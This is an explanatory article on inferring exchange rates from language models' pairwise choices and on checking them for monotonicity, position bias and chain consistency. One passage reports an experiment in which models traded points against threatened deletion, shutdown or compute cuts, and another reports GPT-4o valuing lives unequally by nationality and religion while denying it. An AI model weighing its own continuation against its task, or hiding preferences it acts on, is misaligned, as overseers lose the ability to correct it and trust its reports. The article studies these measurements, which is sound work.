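# Monotonicity and transitivity checks on exchange rates implied by language model choices

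## How a model's choices are turned into an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a large language model treats as equal to one unit of another, for example how many lives in one country equal one life in another, or how many euros equal an hour of waiting. Researchers infer these rates by asking a model to choose between two outcomes, increasing one of them step by step, and looking for the point at which the model changes its answer. Some published rates concern human lives, which is why the research has attracted attention outside the field.

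An exchange rate derived from a model's choices may not be stable, and two checks help test whether it is. The monotonicity check tests whether the model switches its choice only once as the stakes rise, rather than going back and forth. The transitivity check tests whether the A-to-B and B-to-C rates together predict the A-to-C rate.

### From repeated answers to a switch point

Take a model that has to choose between saving one person of group A and saving n people of group B. The quantity that the researcher varies, here n, is the stake. The researcher raises it from 1 to 100 and asks the question twenty times at each step, because a model often answers the same question differently on different runs. The share of answers that favours one option is its choice probability. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

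| People of group B (n) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers for group B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The share crosses one half between n = 10 and n = 20, and the stake where it crosses is the switch point. A straight line between the shares at those two stakes puts the switch point at 13.3. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as an equal step, puts it at 12.6. A third method is to fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to all seven shares and take the stake where the curve crosses one half. All three methods give an exchange rate of roughly 13, meaning that the model treats one person of group A as equal to roughly 13 people of group B. This rate is imprecise because, with twenty answers, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.11, so the true share at n = 10 could easily be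 0.50 rather than the observed 0.40.

For models whose internals are open to inspection, the repetition is unnecessary. A language model gives every possible next word or letter a numerical score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read these scores directly while models chose between investment portfolios. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of the two answer letters, and the model considers only those two, then

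P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster prove that the general form of this rule is identical to a random utility model, in which each option has a value plus random noise and the option with the higher total wins. One consequence is handy here. The probability equals one half exactly when the two scores are equal, whatever the temperature, so a higher temperature flattens the curve without moving the switch point. For closed models Buchanan and Foster had to fall back on repeated answers.

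Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the exchange rate between money and time directly. They asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and 0.5 to 30 times that sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months, then fitted a logistic curve for each delay to find the amount at which the model was indifferent. They excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve from the main analysis, so the published results describe only models that had already passed a kind of consistency screen.

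With the direct route, a switch point can also depend heavily on wording. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) looked for the payment at which models accept an inconvenience. Changing the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the payment, in some cases a hundredfold. One Llama model's switch point was between 1 and 10 euros in English and hardly changed under any other change of prompt, but in Chinese the model refused everything below 1,000 euros.

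### From many choices to one scale

Raising the stake for every pair of goods soon takes a large number of queries, and many outcomes, such as a new law or a war, have no natural quantity. A second method first places all the outcomes on one scale and then computes the exchange rates. The best-known example is also by Mazeika and colleagues, from February 2025.

The prompt describes two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may reply only "A" or "B", a forced choice that doesn't let it abstain or call the options equal. The prompt asks the model to compare two states of the world rather than to act as a rescuer who has to let somebody die, so its answers should be treated with caution as predictions of how it would act. The researchers tested 23 models on a main set of 500 outcomes, which ranged from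 receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, specifies twenty answers per pair. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. By default, the method samples about 9,000 of them, or 7 per cent, and concentrates on outcomes that look close in value and that it has rarely compared so far.

To turn the answers into a scale, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, a kind of random utility model in which the noise follows a bell curve. Each outcome o has a mean value μ(o) and a spread σ(o). The spread allows for the fact that the model's answers about some outcomes are more erratic than about others. The probability of choosing x over y is then

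P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap into a probability. If two outcomes each have a spread of 1 and their means differ by 1, the better one wins about 76 per cent of the time. If the means are equal, the probability is one half, which is the same condition that defines a switch point. A computer searches for the means and spreads that reproduce the observed shares as closely as possible.

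The fit is good. Mazeika and colleagues report that the scale for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, predicted the preferred option in 92.0 per cent of pairs held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a scale fitted to random answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, using choices about saving people and animals and about political policies, and found an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. But this accuracy measures only whether the scale predicts which option is preferred. Most pairs in a mixed set of outcomes lie far apart on the scale and are easy to predict, whereas an exchange rate depends on pairs that lie close together and on the size of the gaps.

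Getting from the scale to a rate takes one more step. Mazeika and colleagues gave models outcomes of the form "N units of X", for several quantities of each good, and fitted a curve to the resulting values:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The logarithm means that each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of value. The slope a_X gives the size of that addition and b_X the value of a single unit. To find how many people of group B equal one person of group A, one sets the two curves equal and solves for n:

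n = exp( (b_A − b_B) / a_B )

With a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 1.15 between the two single-unit values, n comes to 10.

The researchers used curves like these to compute that GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one life in Japan, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. These findings describe a model of that time, and they are derived from the fitted curves rather than from its answer to any one question. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's population to another's when asked outright.

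The published ratios do not show how sensitive they are to small errors or to the quantities compared. The formula takes an exponential of the gap, so small errors on the scale become large errors in the rate. In Zhou and Ackerman's results for DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian had a fitted value of −2.57 and saving a thousand had +2.49, which implies a slope of about 0.73. With that slope, an error of 0.1 in the gap changes the rate by about 15 per cent, and an error of 0.5 doubles it. If two goods have different slopes, the ratio between them also changes with the quantity, so "ten to one" holds only at a particular stake. Mazeika and colleagues dropped goods that fitted the logarithmic curve badly, but two goods can both fit it well and still have different slopes.

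*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) defines an exchange rate as the fitted value of one outcome divided by the fitted value of another, with "no change" set at zero. The definition used here is a ratio of quantities instead. A ratio of values can become very large when the divisor is close to zero. The study gave five models the same choices among 50 outcomes in five settings, including a news article, a school essay and a Reddit post. The overall ranking of the outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. The ratios changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The ranking can therefore stay nearly the same while the distances between values change, and exchange rates depend on those distances.

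### Position bias and the need for both orders

A model can also choose an option because of its place in the list or its label, a tendency called position bias. This bias affects exchange rates more than most measurements because a switch point is, by definition, where the model has little other reason to pick either side. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it, but this instability was observable only when the model was close to indifferent.

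An example from Mazeika and colleagues shows how the order of the options can change the switch point. GPT-4o had to choose between a car and a sum of money. It chose the car over 1,000 dollars, and it chose 10,000 dollars over the car, regardless of which option was listed first. At 3,000 dollars it answered "A", the first option listed, in both orders. Always listing the money first would therefore have put the switch point between 1,000 and 3,000 dollars, while always listing the car first would have put it between 3,000 and 10,000 dollars.

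The usual remedy is therefore to ask each pair equally often in both orders and average the results. At 3,000 dollars the average is one half. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the correct reading, since a model that has no preference but must answer may settle on one letter. They also show that averaging over the orders makes the fitted scale much better at predicting held-back choices. However, the average can be one half across a range of stakes, which gives a range instead of a single switch point.

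Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found cases that the indifference reading does not fit. They posed 18 value dilemmas to nine models, each in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11. A truly indifferent model would appear to do so on about a third of them by chance. Averaging over the two orders puts such items close to 0.50, which looks like perfect balance. When the researchers accessed the two models differently and let them reason before answering, the share of these items fell to 22 per cent for both, and the choices leaned much more clearly to one side. Won and colleagues do not regard the reasoned answers as the models' true values. Their result still counts against treating every repeated letter as indifference, and they recommend that researchers report, next to any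 averaged figure, how often the model repeats its letter.

Testing a series of rising stakes helps to show whether a model that repeats its letter is indifferent between the options or hasn't weighed them. GPT-4o repeated its letter only between a sum it clearly rejected and a sum it clearly accepted, where indifference would be expected. A model that repeats its letter at every stake, from 1 person to 100, has no switch point and has probably not weighed the options.

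Researchers cannot remove order bias by subtracting a fixed correction. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which had a model compare pairs of statements from political science studies, changing the order changed the choice in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another, but the model leaned towards the second-listed statement in the first study and showed almost no lean in the other. A model may also favour an option's letter rather than its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work on 43 models in which a preference for "A" persisted under random ordering, and concludes that neither a warning in the prompt nor step-by-step reasoning removes the problem entirely. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addresses both forms of bias by showing each order equally often and drawing the label letters at random.

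### Two checks on the result

Even when an exchange rate is based on many answers, with the options shown in both orders, the model's choices may not fit a single rate. The first check is monotonicity, which requires that making an option better never makes the model choose it less often. In one example, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares each of seven versions of an outcome, ordered from worst to best, with the same statement. Their win rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. The sequence fails the check because the fifth version wins less often than the fourth.

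A dip of 0.02 might be noise, but a deeper dip near the middle of the curve leaves no single exchange rate. Suppose the share at n = 50 in the invented example above were 0.40 instead of 0.95. The model would switch to group B at about 13 people, back to group A at about 40, and to group B again at about 58, a pattern economists call multiple switching. Any of these three numbers could equally be taken as the rate. A logistic curve fitted to the shares would still give a single figure, which would not show that the model had switched more than once.

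The second check, chain consistency, tests whether exchange rates multiply correctly across three goods. If one person of group A equals 13 of group B, and one of group B equals 2 of group C, then one of group A should equal 26 of group C. This is stricter than transitivity, which requires only that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Mazeika and colleagues found preference cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models, which is evidence that the models order outcomes consistently, but not that their exchange rates are consistent. Their fitted scale can't test this either, because rates derived from a single scale are chain-consistent by construction. The test needs a separately measured rate for each pair of goods. If the direct comparison of A with C then gave 8 instead of 26, and the gap were too large to be noise, the worth of A in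 units of C would depend on which goods the researcher had chosen to compare.

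## Testing whether a model switches only once as stakes rise

Researchers can check monotonicity on single answers or on choice probabilities. With single answers, the model chooses once at each stake and passes if it switches at most once, towards the option that is getting better. In the earlier choice between saving one person from group A and a growing number of people from group B, a model that answers A, A, A, B, B, B, B passes. A model that always answers A also passes, because it never switches from B to A.

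Seven stakes allow 128 different sequences of answers, which fall into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Example | Sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch in the right direction | A A A B B B B | 6 | Passes |
| No switch | A A A A A A A | 2 | Passes |
| One switch in the wrong direction | B B B A A A A | 6 | Fails |
| Back-and-forth switching | A A B A B B B | 114 | Fails |

A model that answers at random passes this test about 6 per cent of the time. A switch point is usable only if the model switches once and in the right direction. The probability of choosing group B also crosses one half when the model switches in the wrong direction, so software that looks only for a crossing would report an exchange rate even for a model that saves group B when it has one member but not when it has a hundred.

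Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, observed several of these outcomes in a game. A model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but picking 3 also brought the model a penalty with a severity from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once, between severity 4 and severity 5, when the penalty was deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 never changed its choice when the penalty was a cut in computing power. Under the threat of shutdown, GPT-3.5 Turbo took the three points slightly more often as the severity rose, the opposite of the expected direction, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

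Economists have long used the same format with people and call it a multiple price list. Bruner (2008) explains that the row at which a participant switches gives an interval estimate of the preference, because the true point of indifference lies between two rows. Switching more than once conflicts with economic theory and leaves no single interval. Some experiments prevent this. In *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) had participants choose between a safer and a riskier lottery in ten rows and allowed them to switch only once. This gives every participant a single threshold, but it can't show who would have switched back and forth. Fitting a logistic curve to a model's answers also produces a single threshold and hides any switching back and forth.

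Researchers disagree about what multiple switches mean. Yu, Zhang and Zuo, in *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, describe a common belief that they indicate low-quality decisions. Chew, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple-switching behavior in choice-list elicitation of risk preference*, study them as stochastic choice, in which the same person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Such variation is always possible with language models. The invented shares in the previous section rose steadily from 0.00 to 1.00 over seven stakes. If a researcher asked that model only once at each stake, about 30 per cent of the resulting sequences would show back-and-forth switching, even though the underlying shares never fall.

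### The check for choice probabilities

Repeating the question at each stake reduces this problem. Let p₁ be the choice probability of the improving option at its worst version, p₂ at the next, and so on up to pₖ at its best. Monotonicity then requires

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₖ

This form of the check also works for outcomes that have no natural quantity. A value ladder, which is a series of versions of one outcome ordered from worst to best, replaces the rising quantity. *Incoherent Values?* uses seven-version ladders on subjects such as personal finances and United States politics, and compares every version with 30 fixed statements, collecting twenty answers per comparison. It excludes outcomes that differ only in amount, such as sums of money, so the steps of its ladders differ in quality and wording. Such a ladder can reveal a monotonicity violation, but it can't give an exchange rate because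 its steps have no units.

Buchanan and Foster run two similar-sounding checks on portfolio choices, but neither tests whether a model switches only once. They call a model monotonic if it favours a portfolio with a higher expected return and lower risk over one that is worse on both counts. This check compares the two portfolios directly, without a fixed third option. Their continuity check is closer. It gradually improves one portfolio, compares each version with a fixed one, and checks whether the probability of choosing the improving portfolio is below one half for some versions and above it for others. A model can pass even if that probability sometimes falls as the portfolio improves, or crosses one half more than once. The models in their study scored at or near the maximum on both checks, but those scores don't show whether the models would switch back and forth.

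### How a fall in the curve can imply a preference cycle

Suppose a model chooses outcome A over a fixed alternative B. The researcher improves A to A+, and the model chooses A+ over A in a direct comparison. If the model then chooses B over A+, its choices form a cycle: A+ beats A, A beats B, and B beats A+. *Incoherent Values?* uses this as its main argument for treating monotonicity violations as a sign of incoherent values.

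The argument depends on the direct comparison because, without it, the model may not regard A+ as better, and the fall would then reflect a badly written ladder. The order is rarely in doubt for lives or money, but it is open to disagreement for policies. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.5, judge the ladders and dropped 46 of the 146, mostly because GPT-5.5 failed to reproduce the intended order or found that the steps also changed something else. They then asked each tested model to compare the versions within a ladder, and the models picked the intended one about 97 per cent of the time. So most of the falls can't be explained by a model ordering the versions differently.

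A fall in choice probability implies a cycle of majority choices only if the probability drops from above one half to below it. If the model chooses A over B in 60 per cent of answers but A+ over B in only 40 per cent, its majority choices form a cycle. If the share falls from 90 to 75 per cent, the model still chooses both A and A+ over B in most answers, so there is no cycle.

A choice probability that falls but stays on the same side of one half can still fit a single value scale. In the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, a large spread pulls choice probabilities towards one half. Suppose B has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and A+ has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 1.5. A+ has a higher value than A and wins 55 per cent of their direct comparisons. But A beats B 81 per cent of the time and A+ beats B only 75 per cent of the time, because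 the model's answers about A+ are more erratic. Differences in spread cannot make the probability fall across one half, because the side it is on depends only on which mean is higher. Falls across one half are also the most serious problem for exchange rates, since they create additional switch points.

### Measures of monotonicity

The measures in use differ mainly in how they treat the size of a fall. Two curves illustrate this. The first is the example from *Incoherent Values?*, which falls slightly at the fifth step: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90. The second is invented and falls sharply at the same step: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.80, 0.20, 0.75, 0.90. We assume 100 answers at each step, the smallest equal number that can produce all the shares in the first curve.

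The simplest measure is the number of switches, meaning the number of times the share moves from one side of one half to the other. The deep dip has three. The shallow dip has one or three, depending on whether the share of exactly 0.50 counts as a choice of the improving option. *Incoherent Values?* avoids this ambiguity by using only steps whose 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely on one side of one half, and it calls a curve erratic if those steps change sides more than once. Under that rule, the shallow dip has one switch and the deep dip has three.

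A second measure is the share of steps between neighbouring points where the curve falls. Both curves fall in one of six steps. Comparing all 21 pairs of points, not just neighbours, gives one reversed pair for the shallow dip and three for the deep dip. A strict monotonicity test fails any curve that falls even once, by any amount, and a study then reports the fraction of curves that pass.

Isotonic regression measures how far a curve is from the nearest curve that never falls. Wherever a share is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and repeats this until no falls remain. In the shallow dip, 0.50 and 0.48 both become 0.49 and the other shares stay the same. The squared changes add up to 0.0002, and the squared distances of the original shares from their mean add up to about 0.488. R² is one minus the first sum divided by the second, or 0.9996. In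 the deep dip, 0.80 and 0.20 both become 0.50, and R² drops to 0.73.

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks for an overall upward trend. It compares every pair of answers from two different steps, scoring a pair as one if only the answer from the higher step favours the improving option and as half if the answers tie. It then compares the total score with the total expected if the step made no difference. With seven steps and equal numbers of answers, the result depends on a weighted sum of the shares, with weights −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. The sum is 7.26 for the shallow dip and 6.70 for the deep one, both more than twelve standard deviations above zero.

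| Measure | Shallow dip | Deep dip |
|---|---|---|
| Switches across one half | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| Adjacent steps that fall | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reversed pairs | 1 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Strict monotonicity | Fails | Fails |
| Isotonic R² | 0.9996 | 0.73 |
| Jonckheere–Terpstra trend, in standard deviations | 13.7 | 12.7 |

The strict test gives the same result for both curves, although the first has a reasonably clear switch point and the second has three. The trend test hardly separates them either, because it gives the middle step no weight and the steps next to it very little. A significant trend therefore shows that the model responds to the stake, but not that it switches only once. The number of switches is the most direct measure of whether a curve supports an exchange rate. Isotonic R² is a useful addition because it reflects the depth of a dip.

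However, the direction of the fitted curve must be fixed for isotonic R² to detect a switch in the wrong direction. *Incoherent Values?* fits both a rising and a falling curve and reports the better R², so a model that switched once in the wrong direction would score a perfect 1. If only a rising curve were allowed, steadily falling data would score 0.

The study uses this feature to explain why the GLM-4.5 base model, which has had no training as an assistant, has a high R² but a very low strict score, suggesting a strong trend in the wrong direction. That explanation doesn't fit the study's own trend test, which counts only upward trends and was significant for 87 per cent of this model's curves. A more likely reason is that the researchers scored this model from its output probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny fall fails the strict test.

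### Sampling noise

If a model's true choice probability is the same at all seven steps, the estimates will still differ a little, and without ties every order is equally likely. Seven numbers have 5,040 orders, only one of which rises throughout. Such a model satisfies monotonicity but would fail the strict test 5,039 times out of 5,040. With three steps it would pass one time in six, so strict scores from ladders of different lengths are not comparable.

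Ties make a flat curve more likely to pass, by an amount that depends on its true probability. With twenty answers per step and a true probability of one half, about one flat curve in 550 passes. With a true probability of 0.98, many steps come out at exactly 20 out of 20, and about one in nine passes. The strict test is therefore easier to pass for models that are far from indifferent, even when neither model responds to the stake. It is hardest to pass near one half, where the switch point lies.

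The same sensitivity affects classifications built on the strict test. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and colleagues computed the differences between neighbouring shares and sorted curves into gradual change, binary switch, minimal change and unstable. Gradual changes and binary switches had to be monotonic, and most other curves that moved noticeably counted as unstable. With 50 answers at each severity, one answer moves a share by 0.02, so a curve that falls cleanly from 1 to 0 apart from one stray answer could end up in the same category as a curve that jumps up and down throughout. The number of curves classified as unstable is therefore an upper limit on the number that switch back and forth.

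*Incoherent Values?* offers two corrections for noise that err in opposite directions. One counts a fall between neighbouring steps only if the two steps' 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. With twenty answers per step, a share near the middle of the range has to fall by about 0.45, for example from 0.75 to 0.30, before it counts, so this correction misses smaller but real reversals.

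The other correction is a bootstrap, which draws new answers at random from the observed shares 2,000 times and computes the fraction of the resulting curves that never fall. The study treats a fraction below 0.5 as a sign of genuine non-monotonicity, but that threshold is too high. With 100 answers per step, the shallow dip would score roughly 0.4, even though a difference of two answers in a hundred is well within sampling noise. A fairer test would simulate answers from the isotonic curve, which never falls, and measure how often dips as deep as the observed one appear.

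Both corrections and the trend test also assume that repeated answers are independent. The study set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its highest-scoring answer nearly every time, and asked ten times in each order. If a model answers without reasoning first, the ten answers in each order are nearly identical, so the twenty answers at a step carry about as much information as two.

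The number of answers treated as independent can greatly affect how strong the evidence for a trend appears. For example, suppose a curve has a share of 0 at the first five steps and 0.5 at the last two. If each step counts as twenty independent answers, the upward trend is six standard deviations above zero. If each step counts as only two, a trend at least as strong would occur by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

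Repeating an identical prompt also doesn't measure the effect of wording. Each step of a ladder has its own text, and a model may react to a phrase rather than to the value it describes. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured variation across repetitions and across wordings separately. Models chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens, answering 50 times at each amount. The switch point of Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when the prompt stayed the same. Across rewordings with the same content, it moved by up to 0.86 tokens, even with the most extreme fifth of the wordings excluded. The switch points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. For a model like Claude Opus 5, testing several wordings of each step would reveal more about the curve than further repetitions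 of one wording.

### Flat curves

A model that ignores the stake has a flat curve. If its answers are deterministic, the curve passes the strict test because the share never falls. For example, a model that always saves group A, whether group B has one member or a hundred, gets the same score as a model that switches once, when group B reaches ten members. A high strict score can therefore mean either that the model's valuations are consistent or that it ignores the quantity the researcher is varying.

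In *Incoherent Values?*, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score of the 16 model configurations but the lowest share of curves with a significant upward trend, and its average curve was notably flat. Its direct comparisons within ladders were almost always in the intended order, so the model could tell the versions apart, but the differences often didn't matter enough to change its choice against an unrelated statement. For example, a slightly better version of a minor benefit may still lose to the prevention of a war. Such a curve is coherent, but it doesn't show where the model would switch.

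Fitting a curve to choices that barely change with the stakes produces meaningless switch points. A logistic regression with intercept β₀ and slope β₁ puts the switch point at −β₀/β₁, and a slope near zero makes this ratio enormous. For the points game in *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and colleagues calculated switch points for GPT-3.5 Turbo of 68.8 for human oversight and −51.1 for free time, on a scale from 0 to 10. None of this model's six slopes differed significantly from zero.

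A significant slope does not guarantee a meaningful switch point either. GPT-5 took the three points less often as the threatened restriction of its capabilities grew, but its calculated switch point was 16.0 on a scale that ended at 10. The model responded to the stake but did not reach indifference at any severity in the experiment. With an open-ended stake such as money, the researcher could test larger amounts, but a severity of 16 has no meaning on this scale.

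Isotonic R² does little to rule out flat curves. It is undefined for an exactly flat curve, since there is no variation to explain. For a flat curve with ordinary random noise over seven steps, it averages about 0.27 with a rising fit only, and more when the better of a rising and a falling fit is used. Separate checks are therefore needed to confirm that the shares show a real trend and that they lie below one half at low stakes and above it at high stakes.

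### Position bias and plateaus at one half

Position bias produces a different kind of flat stretch. If a model answers deterministically and picks the first option when the choice is close, its share at any stake, averaged over both orders, can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. It is 0.5 wherever the order decides the answer. The curve may then be 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which passes the strict test and has an isotonic R² of 1 but has a range of stakes at 0.5 instead of a switch point.

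Mazeika and colleagues' example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and a sum of money follows this pattern. The averaged result is the same whichever letter a model defaults to when a choice is close. In a small sample of close choices, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", but averaging over both orders of the options gives a probability of one half in either case.

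Running the check separately for each order of the options shows how wide the band is, because each order should have a single switch point and the two points mark the ends of the band. In the gambles over tokens, Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's switch point moved by 0.95 tokens when they reversed the order of the options, while those of the other three current models did not move. Reporting both values for Claude Opus 5 would be more accurate than reporting their average.

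Noise can also make a model favour the same letter in both orders. Won and colleagues use a chance rate of about a third for this, which follows from their twenty answers per order. A model that picks letters at random ties exactly in a given order about 17.6 per cent of the time, so both orders have a majority letter in about 68 per cent of cases, and the two letters match in half of those. One repeated letter near the switch point in a series of stakes is therefore weak evidence of position bias, but three in a row would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

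Position bias can also make a coherent model fail if the bias is stronger at some steps than at others. A model that clearly prefers the fifth and seventh versions of an outcome but always picks the same letter at the sixth has shares of 1, 0.5 and 1, which is a violation.

Results from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) suggest that such variation is realistic, although the models there made a different kind of choice, between two pieces of writing. The order of the texts decided 72 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written itself, but only 26 per cent of its choices about the others. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 per cent and 49 per cent of the time.

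The study also reports results for only the items where a model made the same choice in both orders. Applying this filter at each stake would remove the false dip at the sixth version. It would also remove every stake on a plateau, so the researcher could identify the stakes on either side of the band but not where within it the model is indifferent.

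## How often models switch back and forth

The most direct evidence comes from *Incoherent Values?*, which tested 16 model configurations on its value ladders. On average, only 59.5 per cent of a model's curves never fell as the outcome improved. Yet when the models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the one intended to be better 97.3 per cent of the time.

At most, the remaining 40.5 per cent switched back and forth, and the true share could be much lower because a curve can fall without crossing one half.

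### The value-ladder experiment

Each ladder has seven steps. The fourth is an outcome from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of it. In one ladder from *Incoherent Values?*, the fourth step is a human feeling happy for ten minutes. The bottom step is "a faint flicker of contentment", and the top step is a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

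The final experiment used 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements, with 20 answers per comparison. Each configuration produced 3,000 curves from about 420,000 answers. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the share of curves with a significant upward trend.

| Model | Reasoning | Direct comparisons in the intended order (%) | Curves that never fall (%) | Curves with an upward trend (%) |
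|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2 | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 98.6 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8 | 76.0 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | on | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | off | 97.7 | 71.9 | 89.6 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 97.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | off | 95.9 | 60.0 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Small | on | 98.9 | 59.8 | 84.0 |
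| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| Ministral 3B | off | 90.8 | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4 | 54.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0 | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8 | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | not measured | 10.1 | 87.4 |
| Average | | 97.3 | 59.5 | 77.2 |

Part of the gap between 97.3 and 59.5 per cent arises because the two figures measure different things. The first is calculated over individual comparisons and the second over whole curves, each of which fails if any of its six steps falls. If every step had the same independent chance of falling, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about 8 per cent of steps fell.

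The same all-or-nothing rule can be applied to the direct comparisons. Each ladder has 21 pairs of versions, and each pair was shown in both orders, which gives 42 answers per ladder. The 15 configurations tested this way got every answer right on 817 of 1,500 ladders, or 54 per cent. That is slightly below the pass rate for curves, but a model has more chances to fail in 42 answers than in six steps.

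Success on one test only weakly predicts success on the other. GPT-5.4 with reasoning ordered 85 of the 100 ladders perfectly, but only 58.6 per cent of its curves never fell. Nemotron 3 Super with reasoning did better on the curves, 74.0 per cent of which never fell, though it ordered only 20 ladders perfectly. Across the 15 configurations, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.28.

### How much of the shortfall is noise

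The researchers compare their scores with a benchmark of nearly 100 per cent. A coherent model can fall short of that by chance, and the shortfall tends to be larger when its curves are flatter. The invented shares in the first section rise from 0.00 to 1.00 over seven stakes. A model with those choice probabilities, giving 20 independent answers at each stake, would produce a curve that never falls about 89 per cent of the time. If its probabilities instead rose in equal steps from 0.35 to 0.65, it would do so only about 4 per cent of the time.

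Most curves in the experiment probably differed from that second example, since the researchers report that shares were usually near 0 or 1. At temperature 0, a model that answers without reasoning rarely varies its answer. A fall in its curve therefore means that its answer changed in at least one order of the options, and asking the same questions again would not remove the fall. With reasoning on, sampling noise is a more plausible explanation for some falls, because the written reasoning can differ from run to run.

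Isotonic R² roughly indicates how deep the falls were. A curve that never falls scores 1, so the published averages give an estimate of how the failing curves scored, assuming that the researchers counted exactly flat curves as 1. By this estimate, the failing curves of the 15 configurations that gave sampled answers average between 0.71 and 0.88. The shallow dip in the previous section scored 0.9996 and the deep dip 0.73, so many of these falls must have been substantial.

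*Incoherent Values?* publishes no results for its bootstrap or for the share of erratic curves, both of which would give more information about noise. The share of erratic curves is the more important omission because it is the closest measure of back-and-forth switching.

### Wording as a source of falls

GLM-4.5 Hybrid's choices between the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death illustrate how wording could cause a fall. *Incoherent Values?* shows that the model's share of choices for happiness fell twice, between the third and fourth steps and between the sixth and seventh.

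Both falls occur where the wording changes. The fourth step is the original, plain sentence about a human who is happy for ten minutes, while the steps around it are longer and more descriptive. The seventh step adds laughter, tears or an irrepressible smile. The intended order is still clear, but either change could affect a model's choice when the alternative is an alligator's life.

The fourth step in every ladder is the original sentence. If falls cluster around that step across all 100 ladders, the difference between original and generated text is a likely cause. Rewriting all seven steps in the same style and repeating the test would show whether the falls persist.

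The audit of the ladders does not rule out such effects. GPT-5.5 checked each step ten times for unintended changes. Only 9 of the 146 candidate ladders had six clearly clean steps, while 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders contain a step that the audit didn't clear.

All 30 curves of a ladder use the same seven texts, so one oddly worded step can also cause many failures. The 3,000 curves per configuration therefore amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

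### Flat curves and the score of Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning gets part of its high strict score from flat curves, which have no switch point. A researcher can find a switch point only on a curve that rises and never falls. The published percentages put limits on how many curves meet both conditions but don't give the exact number.

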